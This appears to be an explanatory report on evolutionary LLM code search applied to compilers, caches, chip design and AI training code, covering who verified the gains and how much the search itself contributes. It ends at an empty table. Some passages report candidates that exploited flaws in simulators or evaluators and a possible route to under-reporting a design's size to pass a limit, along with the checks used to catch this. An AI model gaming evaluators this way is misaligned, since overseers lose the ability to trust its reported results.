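A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. As it does so, it decides whether to inline functions, which means replacing a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Inlining usually makes a program longer, but it can make the program shorter if the function is called from only one place, because the compiler can then delete both the call and the original function.

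Each candidate in Magellan was C++ code that decided which calls to inline. The evaluator rebuilt the compiler with the candidate, used it to compile one of Google's internal search applications, and measured the size of the finished program. The compiler's existing code checks whether inlining a call is legal before it consults the candidate, so a bad candidate could produce a large program but not an incorrect one.

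The search began with a rule that never inlined anything. After a day and a half, the best rule made the application 5.23% smaller than the hand-written rule in LLVM, the open-source compiler that Google builds on. The search went faster when the language model wrote only the logic and left the numerical thresholds to an ordinary tuning program. That version passed a 5% size reduction in about five hours, and the share of invalid candidates fell from over 65% to 13%.

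Chen and colleagues then tested an evolved rule on versions of the same application from four consecutive months, where it saved between 5.75% and 5.95%. The 8.79% is the average for more than ten other production programs, so the rule also worked on software it had not been evolved on.

Google already had a neural network for this decision, which makes its gain smaller than the comparison with LLVM's hand-written rule suggests. The network saved 8.52% on the same programs, so replacing it with the evolved rule would make them only about 0.3% smaller. The evolved rule is easier to read and maintain than the network because it is 143 lines of ordinary code. LLVM's own rule takes 2,115 lines, but it also has to make programs fast.

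Making programs faster was much harder than making them smaller. Running times vary from one run to the next, and the evaluator has to run each compiled program as well as build it. After 60 rounds, the test program still ran 2.4% slower with the best rule than with LLVM's. A newer model that started from scratch had not beaten LLVM after 100 rounds, or about a week. It beat LLVM only when it started from the older model's best rule, and then by only 0.61%.

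Magellan also evolved a rule for register allocation, which decides which values a program keeps in the processor's fastest storage. The evolved rule gave every value the same priority and performed within 0.15% of an intricate hand-written rule. This is better evidence that the hand-written rule's complexity gained very little on this workload than that the search works well.

### Caches and prefetching

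A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data a processor may soon need again. When it is full, a policy determines which data the processor discards. The traditional policy, least recently used (LRU), discards the data the program has gone longest without using.

The May 2026 announcement says that AlphaEvolve found better policies in two days, where people had needed months. It gives no figures, but the details match *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a project by Google and the University of California, Berkeley. *ArchAgent* used ChampSim as its evaluator, a widely used program that simulates a processor running recorded workloads. The main score is the number of instructions the processor completes per clock cycle.

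On 11 public recordings of Google workloads, the policy evolved in two days raised the number of instructions completed per cycle by 8.2% over LRU. SHiP, the best earlier policy, raised it by 2.9%, which is 5.3 percentage points less. The search started from the code of Mockingjay, a policy 9.5% slower than LRU on these workloads, removed its main components and ended up with something close to SHiP. Both SHiP and the evolved policy predict which data the program will use again, but SHiP updates its predictions when data leaves the cache, while the evolved policy updates them on every access and so learns sooner.

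Gupta and colleagues estimate that designing such a policy by hand would take months, but they don't describe anyone having done it for these workloads. They have better evidence on SPEC 2006, an older and heavily studied set of test programs. There, the search took 18 days and found a policy that beat the previous best by 0.9%. They calculate that the search was three to five times faster than the development of earlier policies, based on times supplied by those policies' creators.

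A single simulator run could take over 12 hours for one processor core and two to four days for several, so the search scored policies on short excerpts. The two-day search simulated 20 million instructions per workload, and the final test simulated 75 million from the same 11 workloads. The final test shows that the gain persists in longer runs, but not that it carries over to other workloads. In some cases, results from short runs did not hold in longer ones.

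ChampSim also runs any policy that someone can write in C++, whether or not a chip could implement it at a reasonable size and speed. The team therefore had to check by hand that the final policies were realistic. (One candidate won by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, which a later section covers.)

A follow-up project, *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), was tested more strictly. It evolved prefetchers, which predict what data a program will need and fetch it in advance, under the rules of the Fourth Data Prefetching Championship, held in 2026. The championship supplies one set of workloads for development and a separate set for the final ranking. On the held-out workloads, the evolved design was 3.8% faster than the official baseline and 0.3% faster than BertiGO, the hand-designed winner. The team ran this comparison itself, but the organizers had chosen the workloads.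 The search took less than two months.

The evolved design had its clearest advantage on a single core with limited memory bandwidth, where it gained 4.6% over the baseline, compared with 2.6% for BertiGO. Gonzalez and colleagues had given this case double weight during part of the search, as a substitute for multi-core processors, which took too long to simulate. This seems to have worked only partly, since the gains on multi-core processors were limited.

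The championship also limits how much storage a prefetcher may use. To check this, the evaluator relied on a size function inside each candidate, which the language model was supposed to update whenever it changed the design. A model could have got around the limit by reporting too small a size. Separate language models reviewed the code for under-reporting, and people checked the final design.

All these cache and prefetching gains are in simulation. None of them comes from a chip with the evolved design built in.

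### Similar searches outside Google

Other researchers have applied this kind of search to computer systems using tools other than AlphaEvolve. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) covers 11 tasks, mostly with the open-source OpenEvolve. One task is to finish a job by its deadline while saving money with spot instances, which are cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), the evolved policy could also move the job between regions, and it beat a strong baseline by 17%. Another task is to arrange a database table so that a language model repeats less work when processing it. The evolved program did about as well as the best existing method in a third of the time.

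*Agentic Architect* (2026) describes a separate project that evolves cache policies, prefetchers and branch predictors, which guess what a program will do next. Google's cache result is therefore not the only one of its kind, though nobody seems to have repeated that experiment.

Evolved rules can also have a weakness that doesn't show up in an average. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule that accepts or rejects requests for a batch of work on graphics processors. The batch has limited room, some requests are worth more than others, and the rule has to decide without information on how many are still to come. The baseline accepts requests in order of arrival. The search used two days of recorded requests from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the held-out test used five later days.

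Rules evolved for the best average result were 29.8% better than the baseline on average, but worse on 7.5% of the request streams. Most of these failures were on short streams, where the rules turned down low-value requests to leave room for better ones that never arrived. Adding difficult examples to the search did not solve this, because large gains on long streams could still offset losses on short ones in the score.

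Karimi and colleagues solved it by changing the score. For each stream, they calculated the difference between the evolved rule and the baseline, then averaged only the worst 5% of these differences. With 100 streams, the score would be the average of the five worst differences. If that average is an improvement, the average over all streams must be too. Rules evolved with this score lost to the baseline on fewer than 0.01% of streams, but their average gain fell to 12.3%.

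This caution doesn't always reduce the average gain. Karimi and colleagues also tried packing virtual machines into Azure's servers, a problem much like Borg's. Rules evolved with the new score had an average gain 14% larger than that of rules evolved for the average, and a 25% larger gain in the worst 5% of cases. Google has published only an average for its rule, so some of its clusters could be worse off than before.

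### How engineers test a circuit

Engineers write most digital circuits as code, often in a language called Verilog. The code specifies which values a circuit stores and how it computes new ones at each tick of its clock. A language model can edit this code as it would any other program.

In this invented example of waste a search might find, the first version uses twelve bits for the sum of a and b. Each number has eight bits, so neither can exceed 255 and their sum can't exceed 510. Nine bits can hold any number up to 511, so three of the twelve are unnecessary.

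```verilog
wire [11:0] sum = a + b;    // before: 12 bits
wire [8:0]  sum = a + b;    // after: 9 bits
```

The shorter version must still give the right answer. A testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and checks its outputs, could try all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. But there are about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs of 32-bit numbers, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. An equivalence checker avoids this by proving from the logic that the old and new circuits give the same output for every input.

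A synthesis tool then converts the code into a network of simple components called logic gates, removes any it identifies as unnecessary, and estimates the circuit's area. Timing analysis finds the slowest path through the gates, which limits how fast the clock can run.

After synthesis, engineers decide where everything goes on the chip and how to connect it. Software can score a layout too. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes a system that produces layouts in hours instead of weeks or months, though it uses reinforcement learning rather than evolutionary code search. Manufacturing the chip then usually takes months, and engineers can't measure its real speed, power use or defect rate until it has been made.

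The evaluator in an evolutionary search can include every test up to fabrication. *CktEvo* (2026) runs synthesis, timing analysis and an equivalence check on its candidates and tries to minimize area multiplied by delay. Under this score, a circuit with 10% less area and 5% more delay counts as a 5.5% improvement, because 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. *POET* (2026) also scores power, but it checks correctness with a testbench, which can miss errors on inputs it doesn't test.

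*EvolVE* (Hsin and Deng, 2026) compared its results with circuits that people had designed for a national contest in Taiwan. The search reduced the combined score for power, performance and area by 17% on average, and by 66% on a data compression circuit. These figures are estimates from design software, and a manufactured chip could behave somewhat differently.

Speed also depends on how much of the chip a test covers. Tools can often check and synthesize a small block in minutes, while simulating several cores on realistic programs takes days. A more detailed simulator would let fewer impossible designs through, but it would usually be even slower. Gupta and colleagues suggest running simulations on special hardware to get both accuracy and speed.

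### What changed in Google's chips

In 2025 AlphaEvolve worked on an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it does. Engineers had already heavily optimized the circuit, which is part of the unit that multiplies matrices.

AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues report that synthesis tools later caught the same waste independently. The finished chip would therefore probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve, which found the improvement earlier and in code that engineers could read. Google has not published how much area or power the change saved.

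The May 2026 announcement makes bigger claims. It calls AlphaEvolve a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient that it was integrated directly into the silicon". This doesn't sound much like the simple rewrite of 2025, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether it is a different circuit. It gives no figures for area, power or speed, and doesn't compare the circuit with what the synthesis tools would have produced anyway.

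Including a circuit in a chip is some evidence that it works, because mistakes in silicon are very expensive, so Google's engineers had a strong reason to check it. It is much weaker evidence that it made a noticeable difference. Another chipmaker, Infineon, told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that its first experiments with AlphaEvolve had been very positive, but it also gave no figures.

### Who has checked the gains?

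The table lists who measured each main result. "None known" means no group outside the project appears to have repeated the measurement.

| Result | Measured by | Measured on | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg: 0.7% of capacity recovered | Google | Its live data centres | None known |
| Spanner: 20% less write amplification | Google | Not published | None known |
| Compiled programs: 8.79% smaller | Google and Cornell | More than ten of Google's programs | None known |
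| Caches: 5.3 points more instructions per cycle | Google and Berkeley | A public simulator and public workloads | None known |
| Prefetching: 0.3% faster than the contest winner | Google and Berkeley | The contest's held-out workloads | Organizers chose the workloads |
| TPU circuit: unneeded bits removed | Google | Correctness checks; no saving published | None known |

InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) similarly pointed out that all the performance figures for the commercial launch came from Google or its customers, and that there were no independent benchmarks.

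Outsiders could check some of these results fairly easily. Chen and colleagues printed the inlining rule in their paper, so anyone could build LLVM with it and compile open-source programs. Others could also try the Borg formula in a simulator with their own jobs and machines to see whether it is useful elsewhere, but only Google has the data to confirm the 0.7%. Google has a strong reason to measure that number correctly for its own planning, since it would lose capacity if the number were wrong. But it also sells AlphaEvolve, which gives outsiders a reason to want more detail than it has published.

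## Does it speed up AI development itself?

Besides the scheduling and chip results, Google has used AlphaEvolve to cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it has slightly sped up the development of their successors. Other uses of AI may be speeding up AI research far more, but nobody has measured how much of the overall speedup comes from evolutionary code search.

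Parts of AI development suit the method because a program can measure the results. Two such measures are running time and test loss, which measures how badly a trained model predicts text it has not seen. Timing a small piece of code can take a fraction of a second, but getting the test loss of a new training method takes far longer because it requires training a model first.

### Faster code for Gemini

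Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices. The matrices are too big for a chip's fastest memory, so the program that multiplies them, called a kernel, cuts them into tiles and works on a few at a time. To multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices using 128-by-128 tiles, the chip loads each number eight times. Using 256-by-256 tiles reduces that to four, but each tile takes up four times as much memory.

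The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on many details of the chip and the compiler. Engineers can run a search for every new shape, which interrupts their research, or write a general rule by hand, which takes months. AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule in days. Its evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, so the search did not depend on the accuracy of a simulator. A bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its output wrong, because the rule only decides how to divide the work.

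Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes that people at Google were using, gave half of them to the search and held out the rest for testing. On average, the kernel ran 23% faster with the evolved rule than with the one experts had designed, and Google put the evolved rule into production. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the two halves.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used routine for the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. It edited low-level code that a compiler had already optimized. The routine became 32% faster, and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs became 15% faster. If those figures refer to speed, the running times fell by 24% and 13% respectively, and the total fell by between 13% and 24%.

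Because these edits could have broken the computation, the evaluator compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. The code is part of a model that Google runs on GPUs after training, so the gain reduces the computing needed to use a finished model but does not shorten training.

### Why 23% becomes 1%

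A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time (1 − 1/1.23). If that reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total (1%/19%). The 1% is rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

In general, making a routine s times as fast saves a fraction

f × (1 − 1/s)

of the total time, where f is the routine's share of it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows how much total time it saves in a few cases.

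| Routine's share of the time | 1.23 times as fast | Twice as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 11% | 30% | 60% |

Further work on the same kernel could therefore save only about another 4% of Gemini's training time. Bigger savings have to come from other routines. Ten successive cuts of 1% would reduce the total by 9.6%, and halving it would take 69.

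Gains could also compound if each improved model found the next improvement sooner. Faster kernels alone must have only a weak compounding effect, because a 1% saving allows about 1% more training, which would make the next Gemini only very slightly better at proposing code. In 2025 Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the feedback took months. As a more direct route, they suggested training the next model to produce by itself what AlphaEvolve now finds through a long search. The engineering time saved may also matter more than the 1%, since a team that needs days instead of months for one kernel can move on to the next sooner.

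Some of Google's customers report much larger gains. In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues announced that the payments company Klarna had doubled the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry and drug discovery, trained and ran models of the forces between atoms about four times faster.

By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of a whole training run requires changing code that takes up at least half of the running time, and quadrupling it requires changing code that takes up at least three quarters. So AlphaEvolve must have changed much more than a minor routine. Perhaps the customers' code also had more room for improvement than Gemini's. The announcement doesn't describe the starting code or the measurements.

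### Agents that run their own training experiments

In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model, using a setup called autoresearch. Like AlphaEvolve, the agent changed code and measured the result, but it chose its own experiments and did not keep a population of programs. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster.

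According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. A full run on eight H100 processors cost about $48, so running all 700 experiments at that size would have cost about $34,000 and taken one such machine two months. The experiments therefore used a smaller model as a proxy evaluator, and the run on the larger model was a useful check on the proxy.

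Some of the gains from one session did not reappear in the next, and Karpathy called them "fragile". The agent also tested hundreds of changes against the same validation data. If one useless change in 20 looks like an improvement by luck, 700 useless changes would produce 35 apparent improvements.

Other experiments use the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed test loss as quickly as possible. The company Prime Intellect entered two agents in a version that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs in two weeks, at an average of 1.4 processor-hours each. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

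The agents' lead did not last. A later comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covers 153 unattended runs by 18 models and gives a human record of 2,600. The best agent, running Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 2,726 from a baseline of 3,290. It made about half of that improvement on the first day, reaching 3,010, and took more than another week to make the rest.

An agent can beat a record and still cost more than human work, so METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared what agents and people cost for progress on the speedrun. Six models started from an already heavily optimized record, and each could spend up to $10,000. METR estimated an "expenditure horizon" for each model, roughly the budget beyond which people become the cheaper way to make progress. The Decoder reports horizons between $0 and $3,300. Careful checking did not confirm the apparent gains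 of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

These horizons may already be out of date, since Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models in Prime Intellect's comparison. METR also warns that reports of AI contributions to such problems, including AlphaEvolve's, are biased towards successes and hard to compare with human effort, and that warning still applies.

The cost of a test rises steeply with the size of the training run. The table assumes $3 per processor-hour, the price implied by the $48 run.

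| One test | Cost per test | Cost of 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| One run in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment | About $4 | About $4,000 |
| Matching GPT-2 with the 2026 code | $48 | $48,000 |
| 100 processor-hours, about the most AlphaEvolve's designers considered feasible | $300 | $300,000 |
| Training GPT-2 in 2019 | $43,000 | $43 million |

Training one of today's leading models costs too much to repeat for every candidate, so developers searching for better learning methods have to test them on small models and hope the gains carry over to large ones. Kernels largely avoid this problem because an evaluator can time one separately, without a full training run. This is probably one reason AlphaEvolve's best documented contribution to Gemini is faster code rather than a better learning method.

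### Is AI research getting faster overall?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. Google had been using AlphaEvolve on its training code since at least 2025, so the system's contribution was too small to clearly change the overall pace. This is what one would expect if most of the gains resemble the 23% kernel speedup that reduced training time by 1%.

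METR reached a different result after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance alone would add about 0.8 times the old pace. Outsiders can't check much of this because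 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers.

Developers can most easily measure and improve performance on well-specified tasks, because these have clear answers. Progress on other tasks could be slower. Epoch AI, a research group, gave a similar warning about an earlier acceleration that seemed to begin with the reasoning models of 2024.

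In an interview on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more enthusiastic account than the company's October report. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next systems.

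Both Google statements could be true. AI might now do much of the work needed to keep progress at its usual pace, or the pace might have increased after the October assessment. The interview remark included no measurement, so it is weaker evidence of a speed-up than METR's estimate.

The disagreement matters most for forecasts. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. But Amdahl's law shows how one could appear. If AI did 80% of research work instantly and the other 20% took as long as before, research would go only five times as fast. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep speeding up the remaining work, including large training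 runs and decisions about what to try.

None of these measurements isolates the effect of evolutionary code search. They also include the ordinary coding agents that engineers use to write and fix programs, which could account for most of the effect. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

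## How much of the credit belongs to the evolutionary search?

The evolutionary search deserves some of the credit, but its share varies a lot between problems. On some problems, building on earlier programs gives much better results than starting from scratch each time, but on others it makes little difference. There is little evidence that islands, archives and other elaborate parts of a harness help consistently. A stronger language model or a better statement of the problem often helps more.

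A success can come from the harness, the language model, the computing budget, or the people who chose the problem and wrote the evaluator and starting program. A new record doesn't show which of these mattered. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) point out in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that a discovery doesn't necessarily mean the method behind it is good. To find out which factors mattered, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed.

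### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve and FunSearch

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed on two tasks, finding matrix multiplication methods and finding kissing arrangements, with three runs of each version. One version had no evolution, and the model received the same starting program every time. Another had no background information in the prompt. Both versions did worse than the full system on both tasks.

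The AlphaEvolve paper reports tests of three more changes, on the matrix task only. AlphaEvolve did worse when it could not evolve its own prompts, when it used only a small model, and when it could rewrite only the loss function (the formula that measures how far a method is from correct) instead of the whole file. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of final scores, so it is hard to say how much each part contributed.

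The test also doesn't show that AlphaEvolve needs its particular kind of evolution, because removing evolution took away the islands and the archive along with the much simpler practice of showing the model a good earlier program.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues did similar tests on FunSearch, using the full-size admissible set of 3,003 vectors as the target.

| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found the full set |
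|---|---|
| Complete, with the Codey model | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

These counts are weak evidence by themselves. If the complete version succeeds 40% of the time, five runs of it would all fail about 8% of the time. The average size of the sets is more informative, and it fell most when the researchers removed evolution or the skeleton. With one island, FunSearch still found large sets.

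The random edits are a good test of what the language model adds. The researchers tuned them so they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and repeatedly had to add operations by hand. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short. But the researchers had expected worse, and they credit the skeleton and the evolutionary loop for the result.

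The FunSearch researchers also checked whether ordinary computing power would have been enough. They ran 1,024 copies of a leading constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a list of conditions, for at least 50 hours each. The solver found a full-size admissible set only for the smallest of five cases, which has 126 vectors. FunSearch found one for four of the five, the largest with 792 vectors. The solver found them for three cases when it was given restrictions that an earlier researcher had worked out by hand.

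### Is building on earlier programs better than starting afresh?

The simplest alternative to evolutionary search is independent sampling, which gives the model the same task description many times and keeps the best program. Each attempt uses fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) because the prompt contains no earlier programs. A fair comparison should therefore give both methods the same number of tokens rather than the same number of candidate programs.

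Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared evolutionary search with independent sampling on five tasks. They ran three harnesses (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times each on every task, for 200 iterations per run, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They also drew 8,000 independent programs per task. An evolved candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens and an independent one between 4,000 and 6,000, so comparing equal numbers of candidates gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

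At equal token cost, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and harness, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. Evolution won by 23% to 28% on the other three, which all used the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that editing a good program keeps producing gains on this problem, while on the other four problems a fresh attempt is almost as good.

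They then repeated parts of the experiment with other models. The table shows evolution's lead over independent sampling at equal token cost, across the three harnesses.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Sending data between clouds cheaply | −1% to 5% | 53% to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
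| Scheduling database transactions | 2% to 4% | 15% to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Serving language models | About 0% | 6% to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

Evolution's average lead on the three computer-systems tasks was about 2% with GPT-5 mini and 30% with Gemini, so the small leads with GPT-5 mini were partly due to the model.

Oved and colleagues' figures only weakly support their claim that the advantage of evolution is often an artifact of counting candidates instead of tokens. After they excluded candidates that exploited flaws in the evaluators, evolution's lead was already 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs at equal numbers of candidates. Comparing at equal numbers of tokens raised this to 12 pairs and lowered the average lead from 9% to 7%. The comparison also covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' computation, because the independent samples ran out. At that point evolution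 was still improving and independent sampling had mostly levelled off.

A lead of a few percent can also matter a lot when the aim is a record. Going from 49 multiplications to 48 is a gain of 2%, and from 592 balls to 593 a gain of 0.2%. On circle packing, where evolutionary search led by 4%, independent sampling with GPT-5 mini got stuck at about 2.53, far below the pre-AlphaEvolve record of 2.634.

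A stronger model can get much closer without evolution. Gideoni and colleagues reached 2.632 on the same problem with independent samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods, independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. Sequential conditioned sampling shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

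Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine mathematical problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. In a test on ten programming-contest problems, with 50 candidates per method, each sampling method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. The mathematical comparison is not quite even, because ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem and sent some of its requests to weaker Gemini models. Still, the results show little clear benefit from ShinkaEvolve's extra components at this budget.

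A study of mobile networks gives better evidence for evolutionary search. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, evolved programs that divide a radio cell's capacity among several services as their signals fade and recover. They ran each method ten times with Claude Haiku 4.5, allowing 64 candidates per run, and tested the winners on 200 held-out simulations. In the table, 0% is the score of a simple fixed rule and 100% is the score of a policy that knows the current state of every signal. The other programs see that state only after a delay.

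| Method | Score on held-out simulations |
|---|---|
| Independent prompting | 16% |
| Evolution from scratch | 32% |
| Evolution starting from the simple fixed rule | 51% |
| Rule written by an expert | 59% |
| Evolution starting from the expert's rule | 65% |

Independent prompting gained little after its first few programs, while evolution kept improving. However, results varied widely between runs, and the gap between independent prompting and evolution from scratch is only about twice its standard error. The two methods were given equal numbers of candidate programs, but their token budgets were not matched. On an easier version of the problem with two services, none of 144 independently prompted programs beat the best fixed division of capacity. Evolution found a program that did, and that program also worked on a real 5G test network.

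### Do islands and archives help?

The simplest way to build on earlier programs is to always edit the best one so far. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, used this as their baseline and added parts of more complex harnesses one at a time. They tested 30 harnesses with four open models on three mathematical problems and generated more than 3.1 million candidates in total.

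No harness was reliably better than the baseline. The best one edited the top program 80% of the time and a random earlier program the other 20%. Its advantage was statistically significant by itself, but not after the researchers corrected for the number of harnesses tested. Complete versions of OpenEvolve, with islands and a diverse archive, came last. The researchers estimate a 3% chance that such a version would beat the baseline on most of the 12 model-problem combinations. Each harness had only five runs per combination, so the study could have missed modest benefits.

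Running several harnesses and stopping the weak ones early helped a little. The best schedule started 12 runs and cut them to five, then two, then one. It raised the average score from 84.4% to 85.8% without using more computation.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, also keep only the best program. In each round, the model proposes up to 512 edits to that program, and the best edited version replaces it if it scores at least as well. This method beat repeatedly editing the original program on circle packing and on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, and tied with it on sums and differences of sets. They tried many ways to add diversity and combine programs, and found them unnecessary.

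Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested a different kind of elaborate harness, in which an agent had to state a hypothesis and a prediction before each experiment. The agent's task was to write a program that finds patterns in DNA. Seven of ten versions failed to beat independent sampling, and the complete version did worse than sampling while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt.

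A paper that reports one run per harness could easily recommend the worse one. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) varied the number and length of runs for the three harnesses in the token study. On the task of sending data between clouds, EvoX came last when each harness had one run and first when each had forty. The best way to split a budget also varied by harness. With a tenth of the full budget on the model-serving task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22.

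A harness may still matter if it gives the model more control. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite the 30-harness comparison as a reason to let a coding agent plan its own search. On a task of making a small program run in as few clock cycles as possible, their AgentDiscover reached 960 cycles, the lowest among systems that all used Claude Opus 5 and had the same budget. They also report better scores at lower cost on other tasks, though these are the developers' own comparisons.

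### Changing the model or the problem

In the 30-harness study, changing the model made much more difference than changing the harness. With the baseline harness, the average score on the Heilbronn problem was 24.5% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, 56% for a newer Qwen model with 4 billion, and 91% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which used a fifth as many candidates per run. For any one model, the method of choosing harnesses changed the average by at most about 12 percentage points.

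The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the harness. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, a suggestion to place circles at the corners and edges, and the name of a suitable optimization package. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve reached its best published packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that gave little advice. A comparison between systems that use different prompts may therefore mostly measure the quality of the advice.

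Changing the mathematical statement of a problem can help even more. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound for the uncertainty inequality, a problem in analysis, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimize and allowed a larger class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached the same bound, 0.3482, for $20 each, a further reduction about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

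The starting program can also matter. When Beck and colleagues withheld the starting code for the minimum overlap problem, their method gave the worst result of the versions they tried. But on circle packing, the method reached the same best score without starting code.

### Do small tests tell us about the record-setting runs?

Small tests are a good guide for someone with a new problem and a $20 budget, but less informative about AlphaEvolve's largest searches. On the kissing number in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 balls and both simple methods reached 438. The record before AlphaEvolve was 592, and a comparison that far below it can't show which method would reach 593. The closest evidence is AlphaEvolve's own ablation on kissing numbers, in which removing evolution made the results worse. Outsiders can't repeat it because AlphaEvolve's code is not public.

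Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at much larger budgets. They cite a later study in which Tsoukalas and colleagues spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found that a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs.

Some of AlphaEvolve's records did not require its full harness. Beck and colleagues lowered its minimum overlap bound from 0.380923 to 0.380898 in 12 hours on eight GPUs, using about 36,000 candidates and an open model with 24 billion parameters. Their circle packing took about 7,000 candidates and was slightly better than any published before. But they reached only 1.1095 on sums and differences of sets, compared with AlphaEvolve's 1.1584.

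Matching a record is also easier than setting it. Later researchers know that a better answer exists, and they can reuse an evaluator and starting code that someone else prepared. A simple method that now beats an AlphaEvolve record might have failed in early 2025, when nobody knew which problems had better solutions that a search could find.

### What people contributed

The table divides the work on seven of the main results.

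| Result | People supplied | The search supplied |
|---|---|---|
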